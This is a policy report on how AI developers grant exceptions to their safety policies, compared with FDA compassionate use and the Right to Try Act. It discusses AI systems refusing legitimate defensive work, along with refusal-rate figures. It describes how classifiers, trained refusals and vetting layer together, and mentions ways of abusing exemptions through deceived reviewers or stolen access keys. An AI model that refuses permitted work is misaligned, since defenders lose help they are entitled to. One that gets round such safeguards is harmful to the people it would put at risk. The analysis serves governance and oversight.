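# Governing individual exceptions to an AI system's default policies

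## What counts as an exception to an AI system's default policy

Companies that build AI models set rules on what their systems will do, and apply those rules to all users. An exception is permission for a named user or organisation to do something that the rules block or forbid. A bank's security team may want one to reverse-engineer ransomware. A government agency may want one because its legal duties include work that the general rules prohibit. Medicine has an older practice of the same kind, called compassionate use, in which doctors treat a patient with an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial.

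Demand for exceptions comes largely from dual-use requests, which serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The same words could come from someone about to fix the flaws or someone about to exploit them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many network defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. An exception lets the developer (the company that makes the model) consider facts missing from the request, such as who is asking, whom they work for, and whether the owner of the target system has agreed. The person or body that decides on an exception is the authoriser. The recorded decision, with its scope, conditions and end date, is the grant.

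The practice is only a few years old. In June 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies" in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it allowed vetted users to be exempted from the classifiers that enforced those protections. Standing schemes followed in 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on February 5. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the tiers and the more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that the company added in April. In August OpenAI introduced two new tiers under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level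 of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three levels.

### The layers of a default policy

A default policy has at least four layers, and a request can fail at any of them.

The written usage policy is the most visible kind of default policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains universal standards that apply to everyone, including individuals using the Claude app, businesses building on the model, and those businesses' customers. The company uses the document to judge conduct and to notify users of the standards it applies, but the document does not block any conduct by itself.

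Developers train models to decline certain requests, or to give a safer answer instead of the one the user wanted. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. Because these trained refusals are part of the model, a developer that wants to remove them for one customer may have to train a different version.

Classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and block those that fall in a forbidden category. A developer can loosen them for one account without loosening them for others. They are also imprecise, and Anthropic tells its users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy.

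Account limits apply to the user rather than to individual requests. They determine which models an account can use. Penalties also apply at the account level. If Anthropic suspects a user of a violation, it may warn them or slow down, suspend or close their account.

A developer can publish one of these layers in great detail and leave the others unclear. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the Spec covers the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Someone who reads only the Spec will therefore not learn why a classifier stopped a request.

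### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an analyst at a bank finds a suspicious program on a colleague's laptop and asks Claude what it does, how it hides and which servers it contacts. Anthropic's written policy prohibits creating or distributing malware, but the same section allows security research on systems that the user owns or has authority to test, so the analyst is within the rules. The likely obstacle is Anthropic's safety classifiers. Anthropic warned ordinary users in an early October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that these classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

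If Anthropic approves the bank's application, it loosens the cyber classifiers for the accounts that the bank's administrator selects. The later text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* places malware analysis in the lowest tier, Defense Access, and states that the usage policy still applies in full. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, do not change. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and it warns that some of approved users' permitted work will still be blocked.

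OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which vetted defenders get fewer classifier-based refusals for malware analysis and related work, while safeguards still block credential theft and malware deployment. Under Daybreak, OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, so even an approved user gets the standard safeguards until an administrator enables access and the request uses it.

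In this example, the exception changes enforcement but not the rule. Anthropic had already permitted the analysis in writing but had no way to tell the analyst from the author of the malware. The change is still an exception, even if one could call it the correction of a false alarm, because the developer has switched off a safeguard that applies to everyone else based on what it believes about one organisation. The safeguard stays off even if that belief is wrong. A government contract of the 2024 kind goes further and changes the written restriction itself, so that the customer may do things that would be violations for anyone else.

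Loosening a classifier may achieve very little for more aggressive requests, because the model itself is trained to refuse them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models respond to requests for exploit chains (several flaws combined into one attack), ways around authentication, and similar advanced work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, the tier that removes the system-level cyber guardrails. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through the higher Daybreak Red tier, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

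OpenAI built this test around requests that its general models decline, so the results don't measure how much Daybreak Blue helps with everyday defensive work. They do show that the main obstacle was the model rather than the outer filter, since removing the filter changed the rate by half a percentage point and changing the model changed it by more than ninety. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting a Mac's stored passwords and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with and without the guardrails, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

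Exceptions to a classifier and exceptions to a trained refusal require different work from whoever runs the process. Loosening a classifier changes a setting on an existing model, while an exception to a trained refusal gives the user a different model, whose capabilities may also differ. OpenAI evaluated one such model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for dangerous cyber capability before releasing it.

### Carve-outs, adjustable defaults and the model's own judgement

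People who do something that a rule appears to forbid often rely on a carve-out, a limit that the developer has written into the rule for everyone, rather than an exception. Anthropic's passage on security research is a carve-out. Its rule against surveillance has another, for journalism and for fraud checks that account holders have agreed to, provided nobody uses them for the purposes that the rule prohibits. A user who fits a carve-out doesn't need to ask the developer, and the developer makes no decision about that user. The security passage does require authorisation, but from the owner of the system being tested. Elsewhere, the policy bans attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards, and the use of Claude's outputs to train other models, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". That wording allows for exceptions, because Anthropic has to give permission to a particular user.

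Adjustable defaults can be mistaken for exceptions because they let one customer's system behave differently from another's. OpenAI (2025) sorts every instruction in the Model Spec into five levels of authority. One is the "developer" level, which refers to business customers who build on OpenAI's models, not to OpenAI's own staff.

| Level | Who can change the instruction | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
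| Root | Nobody within a conversation, and not OpenAI's own system messages | Rules against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm |
| System | OpenAI, through a system message | Rules that differ by product or by the user's age |
| Developer | Business customers, by explicit instruction | Defaults for the applications that customers build |
| User | Business customers and end users, by explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
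| Guideline | Business customers and end users, even by implication | Tone; a request to talk like a realistic pirate lets in some swearing |

The top two levels used to carry equal authority. OpenAI separated them in September 2025 to make clear which parts of the Spec nobody can override in any conversation, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its announcements of later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to the levels.

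OpenAI has granted the latitude in the lower three rows in advance. A user who asks the model to insult them, or a company that has its assistant argue one side of a political question, needs no approval and creates no grant. Only permission that goes beyond this latitude counts as an exception. OpenAI could deliver an exception to a system-level rule by sending the model a message about one customer, but no message can lift a root rule. The universal standards in Anthropic's written policy set a similar limit, since a business that builds a product on Claude cannot waive them for its own customers.

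A user who says "I am a nurse" and asks at what dose a common painkiller becomes dangerous may get a fuller answer than one who gives no background. The model has treated the claim as evidence, much as the Spec lets context override a guideline. But nobody has checked the claim, and anyone can make it. OpenAI concedes that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The Spec also instructs models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level principles, so a stated profession may affect how a model handles an ambiguous request but cannot override a root rule.

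The same nurse would be working under an exception if her hospital had applied to the developer, shown that it employed clinical staff, and obtained looser safeguards for their accounts. Her question might be identical. The difference is that an authoriser would have made a decision about the hospital, which the developer could later review or withdraw.

### The grounds for an exception

People ask for exceptions on four main grounds: professional work, a public mission, safety research and personal need. The first three have formal routes, though these are very uneven.

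The most developed exceptions are for professional work, but they cover few professions. Cybersecurity workers can apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI through published procedures, as individuals for the lower tiers and through their organisations for the higher ones. Anthropic also names a Life Sciences Verification Program, and says such programmes cover dual-use or high-risk work in "select domains". Other occupations mostly depend on the written rules fitting their work. Journalists, for example, have a carve-out from the surveillance rule, but it is of limited use to a reporter whose request triggers a classifier.

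Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harms. The policy sets no eligibility criteria beyond that judgement. OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application form for governments. Successful applicants get looser safeguards for cyber work, but the usage policies still apply to them.

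Safety researchers are unusual in that they often want to attack the safeguards themselves. Permission to do security work on a bank's network does not obviously cover an attempt to make Claude misbehave. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for such attempts, and its *Safeguards* help collection lists a bug bounty programme for model safety. Some researchers get access by direct arrangement. OpenAI provided GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that they could evaluate its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Both are government bodies, but they received access for research.

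Requests based on personal need vary widely. An adult whom an age check has mistaken for a minor needs the error corrected rather than an exception with conditions and an end date, because the ordinary adult rules were meant to apply all along. Such complaints belong with processes like those covered in Anthropic's help articles on age assurance and on appeals against safeguard warnings. Disability can give rise to a true request for an exception. For example, a blind person might want a system to say which of her friends appear in a photograph, but a general rule against identifying people by their faces would prevent it. The cyber programmes would not help her because her request is based on her blindness, while they ask applicants to describe their security work and, for the higher tiers, to provide evidence such as testing accreditations and professional certificates.

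## How medicine handles requests for unapproved drugs

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The evidence comes from clinical trials, usually in three phases, starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. Most drugs that enter trials are never approved. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, cites a ten-year study in which 9.6% of the drugs that entered the first phase eventually won approval.

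A seriously ill patient who doesn't have time to wait for a drug to be approved may request it through compassionate use, which US law calls expanded access. FDA first issued regulations for it in the late 1980s, at the height of the HIV/AIDS epidemic, according to *Going “social” to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment*. The present rules date from FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009) and cover requests for a single patient, an intermediate-size group or a large population.

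### One patient's request, step by step

Suppose a woman's cancer has stopped responding to every approved treatment. Her oncologist knows of a drug in phase 2 trials, but she is too ill to qualify for the trial. She cannot apply for the drug herself. Under FDA's current guidance, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026), either the drug company or a licensed physician must submit the request, and typically the physician does.

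The oncologist first asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, it gives him a letter of authorisation, which lets FDA consult the confidential file the company has already submitted on the drug's manufacture and toxicity. Without the letter, he would have to provide that information himself. FDA cannot force a company to supply a drug, so a refusal normally ends the matter. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required companies to publish a policy on such requests, with contact details, procedures, general criteria and the time they expect to take to acknowledge a request, but it did not require them to grant any.

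Once the oncologist has the letter, they apply to FDA on a form that the agency estimates will take 45 minutes. GAO counted 11 items on it, compared with 26 on the form that doctors used before June 2016. Treatment may begin after 30 days unless FDA has objected, or earlier if FDA allows it. For the requests that FDA allowed in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, the median review took 3 days at its centre for drugs and 19 days at its centre for biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies.

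Section 312.305 of FDA's regulations sets three conditions for expanded access of any size:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease, and no comparable or satisfactory treatment exists.
- The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease.
- Supplying the drug will not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval, or otherwise hold back its development.

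Section 312.310 adds two more for a single patient:

- The physician judges that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does.
- FDA finds that the patient cannot get the drug in another way, for example by joining a trial.

The oncologist and FDA both weigh the risks because the oncologist knows the patient, while FDA may have unpublished safety data on the drug. FDA generally cannot show him these data because they belong to the company, so it can refuse a request that looks reasonable to him without being able to fully explain why. Each patient also needs a separate decision, because a second patient with the same cancer may have another illness that makes the drug too dangerous, or may live near a trial she could join.

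The request also needs an ethics check from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people. The board ordinarily must discuss a proposed treatment at a meeting with most members present. For a single patient, the oncologist can ask FDA to waive the meeting by ticking a box on the form, and the board's chair or another designated member then reviews the case alone. Some boards have little practice with these cases. Officials at a foundation that works with IRBs told GAO that a board might see one only every few years.

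Before treatment, the patient must give informed consent. The oncologist must explain that the drug is investigational and that nobody can be certain it is safe or effective. For a child, a parent or guardian gives permission. FDA generally limits treatment to a single course of a stated length. It will authorise longer treatment for a chronic disease if the evidence supports it, but it seldom leaves the duration open.

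The oncologist has to report adverse events during treatment, send annual reports if the application stays open for a year or more, and write a summary of the results at the end. This reporting stage works much less well than the earlier ones. In a presentation on single-patient requests for cancer drugs, FDA staff said the agency received about 15% of the annual reports due. They also read 100 letters closing such cases and found the information generally useless. For example, an oncologist might write that the patient had stopped the drug because the disease had progressed, without giving a date or mentioning whether the drug had worked for a while.

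### The emergency route

Some patients cannot wait even three days. FDA reserves its emergency procedure for patients who must be treated within a very limited number of hours or, when the office is closed, before the next business day. The company still has to agree first. The steps below combine the guidance with FDA's *Emergency IND Timeline*.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Before treatment | The company agrees to supply the drug, FDA authorises its use by telephone or another quick means, and the patient or a legal representative consents |
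| Within 5 working days of treatment | The physician notifies the IRB |
| Within 15 working days of FDA's authorisation | The physician sends FDA the written application |
| Within 7 calendar days | The physician reports any unexpected suspected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening |
| Within 15 calendar days | The physician reports other serious and unexpected suspected reactions |
| After treatment | The physician sends FDA a written summary of the results, including all adverse effects |

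The emergency procedure postpones the paperwork and the ethics review, but FDA still decides on the request before the first dose. If the agency thinks the case is not an emergency, it handles the request as an ordinary one. After a hospital has used a drug this way once, it generally needs approval from its institutional review board before giving the drug to another patient, although FDA does not intend to refuse a second emergency request merely because the board had no time to meet.

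According to *Early Access Provision for Innovative Medicinal Products in Oncology*, compassionate use programmes in the European Union are for "a group of patients" with a life-threatening or seriously debilitating disease that no authorised medicine treats satisfactorily. The drug must already be in trials or under review for EU-wide marketing authorisation. In the United States, a doctor can request a drug for one patient even if no programme is open for it, whereas the EU scheme first requires a decision on whether to have a programme for that drug.

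### What the approval rate counts

The FDA allows nearly every request it receives. Its drug centre received 10,939 requests from 2005 to 2014, including 8,922 new applications, and the FDA reports that it let 99.3% proceed. Among applications for single patients, it put 24 non-emergency ones on hold, ten of which later went ahead, and denied 38 emergency ones, most often because the situation was not an emergency.

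The table compares GAO's count for fiscal years 2012 to 2015 with the most recent year in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*. Both cover drugs and biological products.

| Type of request | Reviewed, 2012–2015 | Allowed | Received, 2023 | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single patient, non-emergency | 3,047 | 3,016 | 1,549 | 1,521 |
| Single patient, emergency | 2,451 | 2,436 | 793 | 793 |
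| Intermediate-size group | 204 | 194 | 41 | 35 |
| Large population | 51 | 51 | 15 | 13 |
| Total | 5,753 | 5,697 | 2,398 | 2,362 |

FDA allowed 99.0% of requests overall in the earlier period and 98.5% in 2023. The rate also stayed high when requests surged. In fiscal 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic began, emergency requests for single patients rose from 620 to 8,122, and FDA allowed all but 11 of them. The figures do not show whether the extra requests were as sound as the usual ones or whether reviewers had less time to find fault with them.

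Drug companies refuse requests for unapproved drugs far more often than the FDA does. In *Exploring a Right to Try for Terminally Ill Patients*, Lurie (2016), then an associate commissioner of the FDA, told a Senate committee that one company had turned down 98 of 160 requests for a single drug in six months. Another had reportedly turned down "hundreds" in two years. The FDA had stopped 66 of the 7,176 single-patient requests it received over six years.

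FDA's percentage therefore covers only requests that companies have already accepted. If FDA had allowed 99% of the 62 requests that the first company accepted, about 61 of the original 160 patients, or 38%, would have had permission for treatment, but the agency's published rate would still have been 99%. No one can calculate the equivalent figure for the whole country, because companies don't have to tell FDA about the requests they refuse, and no one counts the patients whose doctors never asked.

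The 98 refusals did not necessarily leave patients without treatment, since some patients may have had a trial or an approved drug open to them. The drug was probably daratumumab, a bone marrow cancer treatment from Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pharma firm pioneers bioethics model to get experimental drug to myeloma patients* reports 62 approvals for daratumumab, which matches 160 requests minus 98 refusals. An independent committee advised Janssen on these requests but reviewed only 76, so if the two sets of figures do match, Janssen's own staff handled the other 84.

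The nine companies that GAO interviewed or surveyed gave many reasons for refusing requests. Early in development, a company typically makes only as much of a drug as its trials need. Scott Gottlieb, then head of FDA, told a House committee that "the biggest problem is supply" (BioCentury, *Gottlieb*, 2017). Patients who can get the drug for certain also have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. One company considered whether supplying one patient would oblige it to supply everyone who asked. Some feared that an adverse event outside a trial would damage the drug's chances of approval, though in ten years FDA had partly or fully halted development in only two of 1,033 drug programmes because of such an event.

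Companies also tend to open expanded access programmes late. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* examined 92 programmes for drugs that the FDA eventually approved. Sixty-four began within six months before or after the company applied for approval, and on average patients could get a drug for 14% of its time in clinical development. The study left out drugs that failed, so it cannot show how early companies offer those.

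The 99% approval rate also understates the effect of FDA's review. Lurie testified that the agency makes meaningful changes to 11% of the applications, for instance to the dose, the safety monitoring or the consent form. If FDA has a patient's dose lowered because it knows of a danger, the application still counts as an approval.

### The Right to Try Act

A federal appeals court ruled that patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. The case was brought by the Abigail Alliance, a group named after a 21-year-old who died of cancer in 2001 after campaigning for access to an experimental drug. In the 2010s, a campaign to take FDA out of the process for obtaining such drugs won over most state legislatures, and then Congress. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona policy organisation, wrote a model state law. The federal Right to Try Act became law on May 30, 2018.

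Under the Right to Try Act, a patient with a life-threatening disease who has exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a trial may receive an unapproved drug without FDA permission or IRB review. The patient, the doctor and the company must still agree. The drug must have completed the first phase of trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, it must also still be in active development and not be under an FDA hold. The Act limits FDA's use of data on how these patients fared, and an earlier version of the same report, *Right to Try* (2018), notes that the drug's maker has "no liability" for what it does under the Act. Both provisions address companies' concerns about expanded access, but they don't increase the supply of any drug or require a company to provide one.

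Companies must report to FDA each year. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires each report to include the doses supplied, the number of patients, the uses, and any known serious adverse events. FDA's public *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* gives only the number of drugs: 12 for 2018 to 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. The total is at most 21, since a drug used in more than one period may be counted more than once. FDA did not use the patients' outcomes in reviewing any of these drugs.

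The number of patients treated under the Right to Try law is unknown. FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) found nothing to support President Trump's repeated claim that the law saved thousands of lives, and the White House offered no figures when asked. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% had tried to use Right to Try. Some of these attempts will have ended with a company's refusal.

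Supporters start from the patient's right to choose. The Goldwater Institute describes people for whom an experimental drug "may be a faint hope, or even a false one", but who have no other, and asks readers how much risk they would take to save their own lives. To someone who will die in months without treatment, a regulator's caution about side effects can seem irrelevant. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, still defends the concept, although he now thinks the federal law failed. He credits it with making expanded access better known and pushing FDA to simplify its application. FDA released the short form in June 2016, two years before the federal Act, so any pressure on it must have come from the state laws and the wider campaign.

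Opponents object that the Act removed the wrong obstacle. FDA was already allowing 99% of requests, while companies refused many more, and the Act still lets them refuse. Patients lost the protection of review by FDA, the only body that may have seen all the safety data. Lurie had also warned that "unscrupulous individuals" could exploit desperate people. Endpoints News' *Patients often demand experimental drugs that prove ineffective* reported an FDA team's finding that only about 30% of the drugs requested through expanded access went on to win approval. Companies have mostly avoided using the Act. Alison Bateman-House, an ethicist at New York University, told FactCheck.org that a large company seeking FDA approval for a drug has no real incentive to avoid the agency beforehand.

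The low use fits the opponents' account better. If FDA's review had been keeping many patients from drugs that companies were willing to supply, removing it should have given many patients access, but the reported count is only four or five drugs a year. This does not refute the argument from autonomy, which holds even if only one patient benefits, but it does mean the practical gain is small.

Legislators are still extending the right to try. A bill described in *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) would open a similar route to treatments designed for an individual patient. Montana has its own right-to-try law, with a review board, and the first experimental drug has now gained approval under it, according to *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (MATR, 2026).

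### How well the comparison with AI holds

Like a drug company, an AI developer that receives a request for an exception controls the product, knows more about it than the applicant does, and can refuse. In the programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer also makes the decision that FDA makes in medicine. A developer could therefore publish a high approval rate that meant as little as FDA's, if most unsuitable or unlucky applicants had dropped out at the eligibility page. Readers would need to know how many people tried to apply and where they stopped to judge such a rate.

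FDA's questions carry over fairly well to AI. A reviewer can ask whether the applicant has a serious need, whether the ordinary product would be enough, and how long the exception needs to last. FDA's way of weighing risk is harder to transfer because the risk falls on different people. The woman with cancer stands to gain from the drug, will suffer most if it harms her, and has agreed to take it. If a developer loosens its safeguards for a supposed security firm that turns out to be a criminal gang, the harm falls on the people whose systems the gang attacks, and they haven't consented to that risk, even if the firm signed the developer's terms.

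Most of the argument for a right to try does not carry over to AI systems without safeguards, because a dying person may accept a risk to herself, but an applicant for a cyber exception would be accepting it for strangers. The argument is stronger when the risk stays with the user, as when an adult wants frank information about a drug he intends to take himself. Refusals can also harm strangers, such as a bank's customers if its security team cannot analyse a piece of malware in time. Individual exceptions in medicine can affect other people too, though to a lesser degree. The rule against interfering with trials protects future patients, who would be worse off if everyone took the drug outside a trial.

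A vial of an experimental drug given to one patient cannot go to another, but a developer can loosen a classifier for a second bank without taking anything from the first, so it rarely has to choose between two deserving applicants. It still needs someone to check that the second bank is real and that the request comes from its security staff. FDA handled about 2,400 requests in fiscal 2023, each backed by a licensed physician. A developer with customers worldwide could face many more, from people whose credentials are harder to check. When FDA receives many similar requests, it prefers to combine them into one programme for a group of patients, and the tiers of the AI cyber programmes serve the same purpose. Grouping requests this way means that reviewers look less closely at each person.

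A developer can end an exception to an AI policy within moments by restoring the safeguards on the account, whereas a drug already in a patient's body has to run its course. But the exception is harder to undo, because a working exploit or a dangerous laboratory method can spread to any number of people once the model has written it out, while a drug stays in the body of the patient who took it. FDA's emergency route depends on a single patient receiving a limited treatment before the paperwork is complete. If a developer copied that route, granting access by telephone and checking the applicant within 15 working days, a dishonest user could get everything he wanted before the check took place.

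## Deciding which rules may have exceptions

Before a developer accepts any applications, it has to decide which rules bind everyone, which allow exceptions, and which it should rewrite. A rule should bind everyone if the requests it blocks are too dangerous to allow however good the applicant's credentials are. It can allow exceptions if those requests are dangerous only when the person asking would misuse the response. It should be rewritten if a classifier enforcing it blocks harmless requests because they look like dangerous ones.

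### Prohibited and dual-use work in cybersecurity

When Anthropic re-released the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published the four categories it trains the model's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware development, hiding from antivirus software | Classifiers aim to block all of it |
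| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences), writing exploits, breaking out of a virtual machine | Classifiers block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to "known good actors" |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Classifiers let many requests through but block a large fraction as a precaution |
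| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Classifiers should allow it, and any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic sorts activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders. Ransomware code is very useful to attackers but of very little use to defenders, so there is hardly any reason to write it, even for an honest applicant. Exploits are useful to both, so whether to write one depends on who is asking. Exceptions suit rules on activities like exploit writing, if the developer can check the facts about the user.

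Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page for two other families of models, applied this split to exceptions. Defenders could apply to have the blocks on high-risk dual-use work adjusted, but not the blocks on prohibited work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security researcher Helton describes hitting one of these blocks, applying, and getting approval for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later. The help page rules out adjusting the blocks on prohibited work only "via self-serve application", so it does not exclude negotiated arrangements such as government contracts.

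The boundary between the two categories is partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including hiding from antivirus software, but prohibits them because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks. Since October 2026, Anthropic has also had a shorter list of activities that are prohibited in every tier of its verification programme. This list names neither malware development nor hiding from antivirus software, but it is not exhaustive, so the omissions don't prove that approved users may now do either. However, the middle tier covers "adversary emulation", which means imitating a real attacker's methods, and those often include hiding from antivirus software. Applicants therefore cannot tell from the two lists exactly which activities are now prohibited without exception.

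### A proposal for biology

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort biological questions into three sets. Most of them work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

- **Catastrophe Avoidance** covers a minute share of biological knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get around the screening of DNA orders. Models should refuse these questions from general users, and developers should keep the material out of training data.
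- **Biomedical DURC** (dual-use research of concern) covers methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses. Developers could open these to verified researchers.
- **Related Biology** covers harmless questions, including some that ask for common knowledge about alarming subjects. Models should never refuse them.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions: 249 for the first set, 149 for the second and 144 for the third. For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the questions in the first two sets and answer those in the third. Without the third set, a model could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss biology at all.

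Marshall and colleagues would let biosecurity specialists use even the strictest set after extra vetting, so that they can test what a model can still do once the developer has added its protections. This exception is hard to combine with keeping the material out of training data. A developer can turn off a classifier for one scientist, but that won't help if the model never learned the material. To keep the option of an exception, the developer has to train the model on the material and restrict access to it.

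Marshall and colleagues also worry about users who put together a dangerous answer from several models whose refusals have different gaps. They want developers to share a minimum standard because an absolute rule at one company does little if a rival's model answers the same question. Their benchmark measures refusals, so it cannot show whether opening the second set to verified researchers would be safe.

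### The equivalence test

An exception passes the equivalence test if other controls protect the public as well as the suspended rule did. The idea appears in plans Anthropic published in October 2024, which describe vetting partners as a "compensating control" for loosened safeguards. The vetting would examine a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use.

By May 2025 the idea had become a formal requirement. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) quotes the standard for sharing a less protected model with trusted users. The company had to set criteria for when such sharing was appropriate and show that alternative controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". These controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging, and incident response plans.

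A simple inequality shows how demanding this is. Let *g* be the share of general users who are malicious and *m* the share of them who get past the classifier. Let *a* be the share of approved users who are malicious, counting anyone who has stolen an approved account, and *s* the share of those whom monitoring stops in time. The exception passes if

*a* × (1 − *s*) ≤ *g* × *m*

Suppose one general user in 10,000 is malicious and the classifier misses 5% of them. The right-hand side is then 1 in 200,000, so without monitoring, at most one approved user in 200,000 could be malicious for vetting to match the classifier. If monitoring stopped half of them in time, the limit would be one in 100,000. These inputs are invented, but whatever the inputs, a better original safeguard is harder for vetting to match. The formula also treats every success as equally harmful, which makes the exception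 look safer than it is. Anthropic found that people who trick a guarded model usually get degraded answers, whereas an approved user gets the model's full ability.

Anthropic had much better evidence about how hard its classifiers were to get past than about how hard its exemptions were to abuse. It had tested earlier versions of the classifiers in a public challenge, in which 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got answers to all eight, and they took 50 hours on average. The public report contains no comparable test of the vetting. Anthropic identified two ways to abuse an exemption, deceiving the reviewers or stealing an approved customer's access key, and judged both unlikely because of its vetting, monitoring and security requirements. The public report is redacted, so the company may have had more evidence.

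The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, no longer contain the equivalence requirement. They list access controls for trusted users among the protections that Anthropic will maintain or improve, and Anthropic promises "equally or more robust measures" over time. Because that promise covers the protections as a whole, Anthropic could offset weaker vetting with a better classifier elsewhere. The 2025 standard required it to justify the trusted-user arrangement separately. The policy also recommends that developers make a strong argument that their products won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation covers approved users too, but Anthropic says it only expects to meet it and cannot guarantee that it will.

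### ACUS Recommendation 2017-7

Government agencies faced the same problem long before AI developers did. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted Recommendation 2017-7 in December 2017. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) deals with agencies that excuse someone from a legal requirement in advance, and leaves aside decisions to overlook a violation afterwards. It uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly given the agency this power and "exemption" where the power is implicit. Its nine points, in summary, advise agencies to:

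1. consider, where the law permits, letting applicants qualify by showing that their conduct will achieve the same purpose as full compliance;
2. draft regulations so that waivers and exemptions are not routinely necessary, and consider revising a regulation after approving many similar ones (if the obstacle is a statute, Congress should consider changing it);
3. set standards and procedures for seeking and approving them, as far as practicable;
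4. treat similar applicants alike unless there are extenuating circumstances;
5. announce clearly how long each one lasts, even if it is indefinite;
6. consider inviting public comments before setting the standards and procedures;
7. publish those standards and procedures, as far as practicable;
8. consider inviting public comments before approving a waiver or exemption;
9. explain individual decisions in writing and publish the explanations where practicable and consistent with concerns such as privacy, and consider explaining some typical cases to show what is likely to qualify.

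An applicant for an exception has to show that its own controls are equivalent to the safeguard it wants relaxed. A bank that wants looser cyber classifiers could do this by showing that only its security staff can access the model and that a responsible manager authorises every test. Anthropic's 2025 standard put the burden of showing equivalence on the developer. The two approaches work well together, since the bank knows how it controls its staff and the developer knows what its classifier was preventing.

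The second point is that frequent waivers may be a sign that a rule is outdated or ineffective. In The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions*, Aaron Nielson, who wrote the report behind the recommendation, and Jennifer Nou, who chaired the responsible committee, warn that agencies may be tempted to keep issuing waivers instead of amending the rule. One reason is that a US agency usually has to publish a proposed change and consider public comments on it. A developer can change its own rules without this procedure, so it has less excuse for leaving a bad one in place.

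ACUS does not say how many similar waivers are too many, but the number matters less than what the cases have in common. If a thousand approved users all asked about the side effects of ordinary medicines, the developer should rewrite the rule, because a classifier can learn to allow those questions. A classifier can't learn to distinguish penetration testers asking for exploits from criminals, because the difference is in the testers' employment and their clients' consent, not in their requests. The developer should therefore keep that rule and continue granting exceptions, even to a thousand testers.

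### Narrowing the rule instead

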